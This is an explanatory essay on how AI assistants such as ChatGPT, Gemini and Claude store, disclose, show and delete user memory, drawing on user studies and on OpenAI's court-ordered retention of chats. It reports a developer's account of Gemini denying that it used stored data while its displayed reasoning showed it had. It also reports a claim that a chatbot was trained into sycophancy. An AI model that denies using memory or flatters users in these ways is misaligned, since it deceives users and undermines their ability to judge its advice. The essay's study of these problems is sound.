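ChatGPT users have to open the Personalization settings to see whether memory is on. Temporary chats can mislead people because they don't guarantee a fresh opinion. According to OpenAI, they add nothing to memory, but they can use what is already there unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before she starts. She can't change this later in the chat. A good standing notice would show whether the current chat can use memory and whether it can add to it.

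Advertising is no substitute for telling users when an assistant is storing or using memory. Columbia Journalism Review (2026) quotes Google's assurance that Gemini "understands you", which promotes memory but also encourages users to think the assistant has insight.

In ChatGPT's older system, clicking the "Memory updated" notice opened the list of notes, according to Popular Science's *ChatGPT remembers things about you now*. A user could therefore fix a mistake while she still remembered what she had typed.

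Background synthesis happens outside the chat, so there is no obvious time to show such a notice. OpenAI's current help page describes settings, a memory summary and labels under replies, but no notice when the background process stores something. OpenAI could provide one, for example by listing what has changed in memory since the user last opened the app.

When memory shapes a reply, ChatGPT may put a "Sources" label below it. The user can open the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed, although the label may not include every source. The label disappears when the user shares the conversation through a link. If Anna sends Tom such a link, he may think the advice is general when ChatGPT tailored it to her.

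### Lessons from feeds and art recommendations

Recommender systems, which use data about a user to select or rank items such as posts or videos for them, raised similar problems long before assistants had memory.

*I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) describes interviews with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Twenty-five didn't know that Facebook filtered their friends' posts. The researchers then showed each participant everything their friends had posted that week next to what Facebook had put in their feed.

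Eleven of the 25 discovered that they had been wrong about friends whose posts never appeared. Seven had assumed that these friends didn't post. Some participants had concluded that a friend didn't feel close enough to share things with them. They had attributed an effect of the software to their friends. When a user gets a surprisingly personal reply from an assistant, no other person is involved, so the assistant itself is the obvious explanation.

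Participants who knew about Facebook's filter hadn't been members for noticeably longer than the others, but they used the site more actively. All seven who managed a page or group knew about the filter, and they mentioned statistics that Facebook gave them on how many people each post had reached. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that information in the interface can teach people what they don't learn from the results alone.

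The comparison with assistants is imperfect. Eslami and colleagues could put the hidden posts beside the visible ones, whereas an assistant would have to generate a second reply without memory, and the two replies would differ a little even if memory had no effect. Memory is also sometimes easier to notice than a filter, because a phrase like "since you're vegetarian" reveals it, while users don't see the posts that a filter removes.

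People may know that a system personalizes without knowing why it chose a particular item. *The effects of transparency on trust* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) tested explanations of individual choices, using software that recommended works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Participants rated artworks, received recommendations and picked six works for a presentation about their taste. One version explained nothing. Another had a "why?" link under each recommendation, which listed the features the work shared with others the user had liked. A third showed the system's confidence as a percentage.

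People with the "why?" link understood the system better and included more recommendations among their six works, a median of two instead of one. They didn't trust the system significantly more and were no more willing to let it choose for them in future. The percentage had no significant effect on any of these measures. The analysis covered 60 of the 82 participants and excluded anyone who had the link but never used it, so it can't show how a link affects people who ignore it.

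Accepting more recommendations is harmless when they are for paintings, but it could be a problem with an assistant. If the assistant tells Anna that it recommends the café because it fits her long-held dream, she might find the endorsement more convincing, even though the note about her dream is the reason to give it less weight. Another difference is that the museum software calculated its recommendations from the features it listed, whereas an assistant's software can record which notes it gave the model but not what the model did with them.

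Kizilcec found in *How Much Information?* (2016) that the amount of explanation also matters, at least to people who have had a bad surprise. In his study, 103 learners in an online course graded their own essays and then received a grade calculated from their classmates' assessments. He randomly assigned them to see one of three amounts of information with that grade, and measured their trust in the grading system on a scale from 0 to 6.

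| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when the grade was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and an explanation of how software had adjusted it for biased graders | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of this, plus each classmate's grade and the adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The explanation closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners, and adding the extra figures reopened it. But each group averaged only about 17 people, and the trust score included learners' own ratings of how well they understood the grading. The explanation also presented the adjustment as a correction for unfair graders, so it may have reassured people more than it informed them.

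For assistants, this supports giving a short explanation with the details behind a click, but not waiting until the user asks. A disappointed student wants to know what happened, but a user whose assistant has just praised her business plan has little reason to check, even though memory may have distorted that reply more than most.

These studies are small and at least ten years old, though later work gives some support to the first two. MediaShift's *New Research Shows Students Are Largely Unaware of News Personalization* (2017) reported a lack of awareness similar to that found on Facebook, and later research on university admissions software found that explanations improved people's understanding but did not change their trust. Kizilcec called for others to replicate his result in other settings.

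### Would notices do more harm than good?

Assistants use stored facts so often that people would probably soon stop reading a prominent notice that appeared every time, although there don't seem to be any studies of how quickly people get used to memory notices. Theodore Cheng, in the ACM conference volume *CUI '25* (2025), argues from earlier research that static, one-shot disclaimers in chatbots are largely ineffective.

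One solution is to match the notice to the stakes. If the assistant used a note that Anna prefers short answers, a small label is enough. If it used a note about her debt to advise her on a loan, the reply should mention the note. An OpenAI manager told Axios that she had asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. It recommended one more than her nurse had, based on lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. If a reply like that names the lab result, the nurse can check it.

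Notices can also make people uncomfortable. Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, had 169 people talk to a chatbot about flossing once a week for three weeks. Participants found the chatbot more intelligent and engaging when it quoted or paraphrased what they had said the week before. But those it quoted word for word worried more that it was collecting too much personal information than those whose chatbot didn't refer to their earlier answers.

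The researchers stored everyone's answers, so the chatbot that quoted people didn't collect more than the others, but it made the collection easier to see. If a notice worries people about something that is really happening, their worry is a poor reason to withhold the notice.

Many of the Facebook users got over their discomfort. Nineteen of the 40 were dissatisfied or even angry when they saw the missing posts, but 21 came to appreciate the filter during the study. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with their feed as before. One participant stopped using Facebook because it had not been open about the filter, which made her feel "like I was being lied to". This suggests that companies should tell people early, before they spend months misreading the system. The users of "Day" had already done so by the time they saw its hidden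 profile of them.

Hidden memory may also put people off. In a pilot study in the same ACM volume, Yan, Fischer and Clos compared a chatbot without memory, one with hidden memory and one whose memory users could see. Participants rated how likeable, intelligent and safe the chatbot seemed. Hidden memory lowered these ratings compared with no memory, while visible memory raised them. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they tested a display of the chatbot's whole memory rather than a notice that it was storing or using memory.

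The content of the notice matters too. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews with people about disclosing their disabilities to assistants. Seven participants were glad when an assistant remembered, because they didn't have to explain themselves again. Two judged whether a remembered detail was appropriate by its relevance, and one of them also wanted some indication of where the detail came from and why the assistant was using it.

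Accurate reminders can still hurt. Axios recalls how Facebook showed the blogger Eric Meyer an automatic "Year in Review" with pictures of his daughter, who had recently died. When an assistant uses a note about a bereavement, it should probably show only a label that the user can open to see the details.

A notice can also make people feel informed without informing them. Cramer and colleagues found practically no correlation between how well 21 of their participants understood the art recommender and how well they thought they understood it. *VizCopilot* (2025) reports that showing people the context a workplace chatbot draws on improved their confidence and sense of control, but people who feel in control can still misjudge an answer.

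More trust isn't evidence that a notice works either. In *Not Forgotten* (2026), people found a robot head warmer and more trustworthy when it remembered them, which told them nothing about how reliable it was. (Their ratings of its agency hardly changed, from 4.25 to 4.36.)

Explanations can also help people judge how well a system works. In a companion study, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008) found that people's opinion of the art recommender was related to how well it worked only if they had seen explanations. Companies could test memory notices similarly, by showing Anna a notice and then asking her whether a new chat would give her an independent opinion, or whether Tom would get the same advice. Her answers would be more informative than her rating of the notice.

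### Ask first, or let users review later?

The most cautious system would ask before storing anything. For ChatGPT's old list of notes, this would have been less annoying than it sounds. Dash and colleagues' figures imply about 30 questions for the average participant with notes, or at most about one every three conversations. Only about two would have concerned especially sensitive matters, such as health, so asking only about those would have bothered few people.

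The numbers may be higher now, judging by how much ChatGPT stored in Jarin and colleagues' test. And someone who has clicked "yes" 30 times has probably stopped thinking about the question.

Turning memory on by default and letting users review it later avoids these interruptions, but it relies on people going back to look. Research on other choices, such as pension saving, has generally found that people tend to stay with the default. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment comparing memory defaults in assistants.

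In the Facebook study, at least 13 participants began using the feed's settings for the first time after the researchers showed them the filter. The settings had always been available, but these participants had no reason to use them before. This suggests that later review would probably work better if the system regularly told users that there was something new to review.

Companies already leave some memory off until someone allows it. Anthropic does this for sensitive topics in Claude, and OpenAI turns off its newer memory system by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in workspaces for regulated industries. But when OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to past conversations by default, VentureBeat's *ChatGPT's memory can now reference all past conversations* reported that people were uncomfortable with how much information it had.

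Users could also set rules in advance. *What should AI forget?* collected 179 cases from 146 people who wanted an assistant to forget something they had told it, and sorted the information into 15 categories. Some categories, such as experiences that had left people emotionally vulnerable, go beyond the usual lists of sensitive data. The researchers then built FENCE, which lets a user choose categories once and keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory. The assistant can still use the information during that conversation, and the user can make exceptions.

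Fifteen people tried both FENCE and the usual method of deleting memories afterwards. They described FENCE as more usable and trustworthy, and said they had a clearer idea of what the system would remember. They preferred making one decision in advance to dealing with each memory separately. But everyone in the study had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so they may value such rules more than other users would. FENCE also blocks whole conversations, so if a user mentions a useful detail about her work schedule while discussing her depression, that detail is lost.

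Permission to store something need not include permission to use it in every conversation. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends that users of companion software be able to limit the use of a remark about trouble at work to conversations about that trouble, and that the system ask before using it more widely. This is untested design advice, but it would prevent many of the stray mentions of personal details that people find unsettling.

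### A standard for disclosure

The evidence supports different rules for ordinary and sensitive information. The assistant can store ordinary details by default if it tells the user, either in the chat or in a list of changes at her next visit. It should store sensitive details only after she agrees, either case by case or through a rule she sets once. Every chat should also show whether the assistant can use memory and whether it can add to it.

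Every reply the model writes with stored information in its context window should have a small label that links to the notes and their sources. If a note could have swayed advice on something important, the reply should mention the note and offer an answer without it. Anna might read, "This answer used a note about how much you want the café. Get an answer without it?"

Offering a second answer has the weakest support, because nobody seems to have tested it. The idea is based on how much more often some models side with users they have notes about. Only one small study supports the rule for sensitive details, but mistakes with those details have greater consequences.

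The standard would make assistants somewhat less convenient. A user who ignores the question about health would have to mention her nut allergy again in each new chat. Software would have to recognize sensitive details, which GPT-4o did only moderately well in Dash and colleagues' study, so the system would sometimes store things it should have asked about and sometimes ask unnecessarily. Generating second answers would take extra computing power. Seeing how their assistant worked would also make some users like it less, as happened with six of the 30 Facebook users who answered the follow-up email.

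## Can users see everything the assistant uses about them?

A label under the assistant's reply helps Anna only if it leads to the notes that affected the advice. If it leads to a note about her night shifts but not the one about the café, she may think she has checked the advice when she hasn't.

Depending on the product, users have up to four ways to look.

| Way to look | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
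|---|---|---|
| List of saved memories | The wording of each note | Anything the assistant takes from past chats or connected apps |
| Memory summary | An overview, including things the system inferred | Details the company leaves out |
| Source label under a reply | Some of the chats, notes or files behind that reply | Other things that shaped it |
| Asking the assistant | Sometimes text that the other displays leave out | Anything the model can't see when it answers |

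Of these, the list shows most exactly what the assistant uses, though only for the notes it contains. ChatGPT originally pasted the same list into the context window, so users could see the same text the model received. They can no longer do this for most of what ChatGPT remembers.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI says the memory summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT remembers. It may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or taken from sources that OpenAI doesn't display individually. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable.

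Omissions from what users can see matter more now that the system writes the profile itself. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that a user can quickly spot an error in something she stated, but a wrong assumption is harder to see and can shape every later answer.

OpenAI has also become more cautious in what it claims about source labels. In January 2026 it announced that any past chat used to answer a question would appear as a source, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. In May it introduced labels that also cover saved memories, but admitted that they may not show every factor behind an answer, VentureBeat reported. Both statements could be true, since the first was only about past chats. OpenAI promised to make the labels more comprehensive, but its help page still has the same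 warning.

Assistants can use some personal information without the memory feature. OpenAI may use limited context about a user for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even if she has turned memory off. Gemini uses a user's general location by default, which it gets from her internet connection or the home and work addresses in her Google account.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes the memory summary as a place to see what Gemini "understands about you", which is vaguer than saying it shows everything Gemini can use. Keverenge found that the summary sorts details into categories such as work and relationships and includes a history of changes.

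Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tested the summary by asking Gemini in Afrikaans to remember that she had two cats. The fact appeared in the summary in English, so the summary can differ from what the user typed, and possibly from what the model reads. After she removed the fact, Gemini could no longer tell her how many cats she had, but it could still tell her that she had changed something about cats. The model had evidently received some trace of the edit, perhaps from the change history or an earlier message.

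*Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google's announcement of the feature, says users "won't have to guess where an answer comes from", but Google promises there only that Gemini "will try" to reference or explain the information it used. An older Google help page warns that the label "Your saved info" sometimes appears by mistake. Users therefore can't be sure from the presence or absence of a label whether memory affected an answer.

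Anthropic makes the strongest promise. It says the settings list everything Claude remembers under Topics, in short files that users can read and edit. It also says users can get their memory in a data export.

This promise doesn't cover the old conversations that Claude can search. Those searches are visible in the chat, but Anthropic doesn't describe a similar label for replies that use a memory entry. A Claude user may therefore be able to read every entry and still not know which ones affected the advice she received.

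### Why asking the assistant isn't enough

OpenAI and Google both suggest asking the assistant what it remembers. Google gives the prompt "What do you know about me?", which is supposed to bring up the memory summary. Ellis found that asking Gemini gave inconsistent results and didn't always reveal how much it remembered.

The model can see only the notes in its context window. If Anna asks what the assistant remembers and the software has inserted all of her notes, the model can copy them out. Her question may then reveal more than the summary does. Willison got ChatGPT to print his profile in 2025. But if the software has inserted only 10 of her 40 notes, the model can't see the other 30. It may still write "That's everything I know about you", because that is a natural way to end such an answer.

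Asking about a particular reply is even less reliable. Suppose Anna asks, "How did you know I wanted to open a café?" The software may select different notes for this question, so the note used for the earlier reply may no longer be in the context window. The model will probably still give a plausible explanation, such as that it guessed or that she mentioned the café earlier in the chat. Even if the note is still there, the explanation is new text, not a record of the calculations that produced the earlier reply.

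An assistant may also say it didn't use memory when it did. Its training text includes many statements by and about older chatbots that had no memory, and a company can instruct it not to discuss the feature.

In *I caught Google Gemini using my data and then covering it up* (late 2025), the developer JakaJancar describes asking Gemini a routine programming question. The reply mentioned a tool the developer had used before. Gemini then denied having used stored information, but its displayed reasoning referred to the memory feature and to not being allowed to reveal it.

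This is one person's account, and displayed reasoning is text the model generates, so the account can't establish exactly what Google's instructions were. But it shows why users shouldn't treat "I don't have access to your past chats" as proof that the assistant has no access.

### Should companies hide unflattering notes?

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, has said that when his team first released memory, they intended to let people see and edit what the system had written about them. But people who read "Has narcissistic tendencies" replied "No I do not!", so the team hid the profiles. Willison identifies the product as Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which had its own chatbot. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* took Parakhin to be talking about ChatGPT.

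Parakhin argued with his team about this until they showed him his own profile, which upset him badly. He presumably understood the software better than most users, so telling users that such a note is only a guess may not make it much less hurtful.

There are other reasons to hide some notes. A user might delete an unwelcome note that improves the answers she gets. For example, "underestimates how long tasks take" could help an assistant plan her week. A page that displays her depression or her doubts about her marriage could also do harm if her husband sees it on her phone.

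But hiding a note doesn't stop the model from using it. If the note is wrong, the user is probably the person best placed to notice, and hiding it prevents her from correcting it. A user who responds "No I do not!" may be reacting out of wounded pride, or she may be right. We can't tell from Parakhin's posts how many people objected, how many had good reason to, or whether they would have calmed down, as many of the Facebook users did.

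The company could often write a better note instead. "Asked four times for help answering criticism from her manager" is less hurtful than "is defensive", and the user can check whether it is accurate. It also leaves open the possibility that her manager is unreasonable.

If a note is too insulting to show the person it describes, that is a good reason not to store it, just as Claude doesn't store sensitive topics by default. Putting useful but unwelcome notes behind an extra click or a password would protect the user from surprises and from other people reading them, while still letting her see them.

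### Profiles that people can examine

Long before chatbots had memory, the computer scientist Judy Kay argued for "scrutable" user models, which let people examine and understand what a system has recorded about them. In *The um Toolkit for Cooperative User Modelling* (1995), she described software that recorded the evidence for each conclusion about a user and where that evidence came from.

For example, software that teaches people to use a text editor might conclude that someone knows a command because she has used it. With Kay's approach, she can look up the reason and object that she only copied the command from a friend. The software then adds her objection to the evidence. An AI assistant's memory summary usually shows users only the conclusion.

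Recommender systems often represent people's tastes as long rows of numbers that people can't interpret. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) argued that it may be possible to use descriptions in ordinary language instead. People could then question the description, correct it and perhaps take it to another service, though the paper proposed this idea without running an experiment.

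ChatGPT's synthesized profile looks a lot like what they proposed. But readable text gives people control only if the system uses the same text they read. If the summary is a shortened copy, Anna may correct a sentence in it while the model still receives the old version from somewhere else.

Some evidence suggests that understanding a system helps people fix it. In *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people used a music recommender for five days, some after a tutorial on how it chose songs. Those whose understanding of the recommender improved most were significantly more likely to get it to work to their satisfaction. People who cared more about music may have learned more and tried harder, so better understanding may not be the whole explanation.

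In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness of explanations (how truthful they are) and their completeness (how much of the system they cover). Completeness seemed to help people's mental models more than soundness did. Very oversimplified explanations made people work harder and trust the explanations less.

The study by Kulesza and colleagues had only 17 participants, but it helps balance Kizilcec's finding that extra detail reduced disappointed students' trust, because it measured understanding as well as trust. A short memory summary might be pleasant to read but leave users with a poor idea of what affects their answers.

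Facebook once had two displays very similar to ChatGPT's. Users could click "Why am I seeing this?" on an ad and open a page of attributes that Facebook had inferred about them. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested both in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They built a browser extension that collected the ads shown to volunteers and Facebook's explanations for them, then bought ads aimed at those volunteers. Because they had chosen the targeting for these ads, they could compare Facebook's explanations with the real reasons.

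The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. If an advertiser had chosen several attributes, Facebook named at most one, and tended to pick the most common. If an ad targeted people with both a common interest and a rare, sensitive one, the explanation could therefore mention only the common interest. The page of attributes also left out information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data.

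A source label could also be entirely true and still mislead Anna.

### How to test what users can see

We can measure this with two tests. The first is coverage, the share of stored items that the user can see. If the system has 40 notes about Anna and her summary shows 36 of them, coverage is 90 percent.

The second is causal faithfulness, the extent to which the items the assistant shows as sources for a reply are the ones that changed it. To measure it, a tester removes one item, asks the same question in many new chats, and compares the replies with those the assistant gives when the item is present. Repetition is necessary because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

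Suppose Anna's plan for the café is bad, and the source label names only the note about her night shifts. The note about how much she wants the café is one of the four that her summary leaves out. A tester with full access to the system asks about the plan 200 times under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| Notes the model receives | Replies that endorse the plan |
|---|---|
| All 40 | 140 of 200 (70%) |
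| All except the night-shift note | 138 of 200 (69%) |
| All except the café note | 64 of 200 (32%) |
| None | 60 of 200 (30%) |

With 200 replies per condition, chance can easily produce a difference of up to about 9 percentage points. The 1-point change from removing the night-shift note could therefore be due to chance, but the 38-point change from removing the café note is far too large for that. Memory as a whole adds 40 points, so the café note accounts for nearly all of its effect. Yet that note appears in neither the label nor the summary, even though the summary shows 90 percent of the notes.

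Anna can ask a few times with and without memory, but this will reliably reveal only very large effects. If she collects ten replies each way, chance alone could produce a difference of about 40 percentage points. She would need about 350 replies each way to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 70 to 60 percent.

Testers can also miss an effect if they remove only one note at a time. If another note records that Anna is saving for a café, the model may keep endorsing her plan after the tester removes the first. Testers therefore need to remove related notes together as well as separately.

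Users can run a cruder version of this test. Google describes a "Try without personalization" option that regenerates a Gemini reply, and Claude users can pause memory and ask again. A new chat works better, because Gemini can still use earlier messages in a conversation after the user turns personalization off. These controls remove all the notes at once, so they may show that memory affected the reply but not which note affected it.

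Outside researchers can't remove a hidden note they don't know exists, but they can introduce a known influence themselves, as Andreou and colleagues did. For example, they could mention a distinctive detail in one test account and not in another, check whether the first account displays it, and compare the two accounts' replies to the same questions. There don't seem to be published coverage or causal faithfulness results for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

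### A standard for inspection

Users should be able to read every stored item that the software can give the model, in the same words the model receives. A short summary is a good first page if it links to everything else and shows how much it leaves out. Each item should link to its evidence, as in Kay's software.

Users should also be able to see what the software inserted into the prompt for each reply. This list should come from the software's own log, because the model can't reliably report it. VentureBeat warned that ChatGPT's source labels could otherwise disagree with businesses' own logs. Malcolm Harkins of the security company HiddenLayer told VentureBeat that the labels were "directionally useful but insufficient" on their own for businesses.

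If a user asks in a chat what the assistant remembers about her, the assistant should look up the stored record and link to it instead of relying on whatever notes are in its context window. If the company withholds something for safety reasons, it should at least tell users what kind of information it is and why they can't see it.

Companies should publish their coverage with separate figures for sensitive subjects, because overall coverage of 90 percent would be much less reassuring if all the missing notes were about health. They should also test causal faithfulness on questions about subjects like money, medicine and relationships, where a hidden influence could do the most damage.

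Even a complete log shows only what the model received, not which parts affected the reply. Testing each of Anna's 40 notes separately, with 200 replies per note, would take 8,000 replies for a single question, plus 200 for comparison. Companies can do this for a sample of questions but not for every piece of advice.

Coverage is also hard to define when a profile is written as continuous prose. "A nurse who works nights and worries about money" could count as one item or three, so the percentage depends on how the company counts. If the assistant can search old chats, any sentence in them could affect an answer, and few users will read years of conversations to find the relevant ones.

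Some of what users want to know isn't in the notes. Parakhin said that objections to the profiles led to training that made the chatbot extremely sycophantic, and that turning memory off doesn't undo this because the training changed the model itself. So Anna could read every note about herself and still not learn that the assistant praises her café because a company trained the model to please users.

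## What happens when a user deletes memory or turns it off?

Suppose Anna finds out that ChatGPT has a note about how much she wants to open a café, and she deletes the note to get an opinion that doesn't depend on it. This may change less than she expects, because ChatGPT can often find the same fact somewhere else.

### One fact in five places

Anna first mentioned the café in a chat in April, and ChatGPT saved a memory about it. The plan also appears in her memory summary. She uploaded a draft budget for the café, and ChatGPT kept the file in her Library, which stores files separately from chats. She has also connected her Gmail, which contains an email to a landlord about a shop.

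The table applies the rules in OpenAI's main help page on memory and in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| What Anna does | What it removes | Where the café plan can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the April chat | The chat, from her account at once and normally from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Saved memory, summary, file, email |
| Archives or locks the chat | Nothing | All five places |
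| Deletes the saved memory | The note, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | Chat, summary, file, email |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Nothing | All five places |
| Deletes the budget from her Library | The file | Chat, saved memory, summary, email |
| Disconnects Gmail | ChatGPT's future access to her email | Chat, saved memory, summary, file, and any chat that already used the email |

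To get rid of the plan, Anna has to remove it from all five places and from any other chat in which she mentioned it. It seems safer to remove the chats and files first and the notes last. If she deletes the note first and leaves memory on, the background process could find the café in the April chat and write a new note about it.

Using "Don't mention this again" could even make things worse for Anna. OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT will refer to the information less. If the café plan still makes the assistant more encouraging, Anna will no longer see the remark that might have alerted her to the plan's influence.

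She can also ask ChatGPT in a chat to forget the café. But her request mentions the café too, and deleting a saved memory doesn't remove mentions of it from past conversations. So she should check in the settings that the note is gone, and then delete the chat in which she asked.

Deleting a chat isn't enough to erase what Claude or Gemini remembers from it either. Jarin and colleagues deleted their test chats before checking what the assistants remembered, so everything they found had remained after the chats were gone.

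Claude users can delete individual memory entries. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations, so a user who wants it to forget something should delete both the entry and the chat. In Gemini, deleting a fact can leave a trace of the edit, as Ellis found with her cats. Pausing memory in Claude or regenerating a Gemini reply without personalization is useful for a second opinion, but it doesn't delete anything.

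### Turning memory off and on again

Turning memory off is quicker than finding and deleting every copy of a memory. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT neither creates nor uses memories while the setting is off. This is still broadly true, apart from a safety exception that OpenAI has since described.

The effect of turning memory off is harder to predict because accounts have different switches. Some have one for saved memories and another for chat history. If Anna turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from her past chats for deletion within 30 days, but her saved memories and the chats themselves stay. If she turns off "Reference saved memories", "Reference chat history" also turns off, but OpenAI warns that her saved memories stay in her account until she deletes them.

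ChatGPT accounts with the memory summary may have a "Delete and turn off memory" button. OpenAI says it deletes the remembered information shown in the summary. The summary doesn't show everything ChatGPT remembers, so it's unclear from this wording whether the button also deletes the rest.

If Anna turns memory on again in December, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in her history, and it could make a new note about the café from the April chat. Someone who doesn't know this might think the company never deleted the old note.

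The only way to prevent this is to delete the old chats, which may also contain recipes, letters and advice that she wants to keep. She could have limited the problem by discussing the café in a project with "project-only" memory, since chats outside such a project can't draw on the conversations in it. Since August 2026, users have also been able to change this setting for existing projects that they don't share, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, although the change can take a few hours.

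### Temporary chats now come in two kinds

A temporary chat stays out of the chat history. In 2024 OpenAI said that temporary chats "won't use memory", but on August 27, 2026, it began letting users choose between a personalized temporary chat, which can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins (connections to other apps), and an unpersonalized one, which uses none of these.

At launch, temporary chats were unpersonalized unless the user chose otherwise. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT: Temporary chat can now use your saved memories* confirmed this in a free account in Germany two days later. OpenAI's current help page, *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, tells users to choose between personalized and unpersonalized before their first message but doesn't name a default, so Anna should check the menu each time, especially if she learned the old rule.

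Neither kind of temporary chat creates memories. But if Anna saves one, it becomes a regular chat, and ChatGPT may use it to personalize later replies if memory is on, even if the chat started unpersonalized. OpenAI may keep a copy of any temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If a custom version of ChatGPT sends data from the chat to another company, that company may keep that data longer.

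### Four things "forget" can mean

When Anna clicks a button to make ChatGPT forget her café, she could be expecting any of four promises.

| Promise | What it means for the café plan | How close ChatGPT comes |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | The assistant doesn't bring it up | "Don't mention this again" makes mentions less frequent |
| Not used | It has no effect on any reply | Turning memory off or using an unpersonalized temporary chat, with an exception for safety |
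| Not stored | The company has no copy of it | Deleting it everywhere and waiting 30 days, with exceptions for security and the law |
| Not recoverable | Nobody can bring it back, and no software can work it out again from what is left | No control guarantees this |

An assistant can keep one of these promises and break another. For example, a note can influence a reply that never mentions it. A company can also keep a copy of the plan in an archive that the assistant never reads. This breaks the promise not to store the plan but doesn't affect the advice Anna gets.

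Facts can also remain in other notes. If ChatGPT has inferred from the café chats that Anna "is thinking of leaving nursing", deleting every sentence with the word "café" may not remove that inference, which could still affect what the assistant says about her career.

OpenAI says neither the user nor its support staff can restore a deleted chat, but copies may remain. The 30-day deletion rule doesn't apply to chats that OpenAI had already separated from the user's account and stripped of identifying details, or to those it must keep for security or legal reasons.

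### The court order that kept deleted chats

In 2025 the legal exception affected most ChatGPT users. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for using their articles to train models, and they wanted ChatGPT's past output as possible evidence. On May 13 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete. A few days later the court refused to reconsider because it thought it was too early to judge whether the order was excessive (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*).

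OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and lost in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Stein thought the court could reasonably infer that some users would want to delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts but not Enterprise or Edu accounts, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It also applied to temporary chats. Many users were angry when they found out. VentureBeat quoted one post, viewed more than a million times, that began, "You’re telling me my deleted chatgpt chats are actually not deleted".

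OpenAI stored the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and it could use them only to meet its legal obligations. So there is no reason to think they influenced later replies. During those months, OpenAI could still promise not to use a deleted chat to personalize answers, but it couldn't promise to erase the chat.

The publishers and OpenAI then negotiated an end to the duty. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York on October 9, ended it as of September 26, with two main exceptions. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains the publishers had listed,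 mostly news sites, wherever the users were.

Later that October OpenAI described the remaining data as a limited set from April to September 2025. The set presumably starts in April because chats deleted in the middle of that month could still have been awaiting permanent deletion when the order arrived. If an American deleted a chat that summer, OpenAI may therefore have stored it long after the 30 days were up.

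The dispute over deletion continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs, among other things, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A company that keeps more logs to avoid such accusations can face complaints from its users.

### Do users notice when a control doesn't work?

A user who deletes a note can see that it has disappeared from the list, but not whether the assistant has stopped using it. YouTube users have a similar problem when they tell the site to stop showing them certain videos.

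*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla Foundation study, tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube videos. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's group, such as pressing "dislike" or removing the video from the watch history. In a control group, the button did nothing (Popular Science, *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*).

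The extension recorded more than 567 million recommended videos. The researchers reviewed about 40,000 pairs of videos to find out how often YouTube kept recommending videos like the ones people had rejected. Engadget reported how many unwanted recommendations each control prevented.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
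| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

So even the best control let through more than half of the unwanted recommendations. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants and found that people felt the controls didn't change their recommendations at all, which slightly understates the controls' effect.

Removing a video from the watch history is the closest of these to deleting a memory. YouTube could still infer the same interest from other videos the person had watched, which may be why removal only partly worked. Similarly, ChatGPT can find the café in another chat. The percentages don't apply to assistants, because ranking videos is different from answering questions.

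People may also be satisfied with a control that does nothing. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) describes an interview study and an online study in which people used settings for a social media feed. Participants were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting was random.

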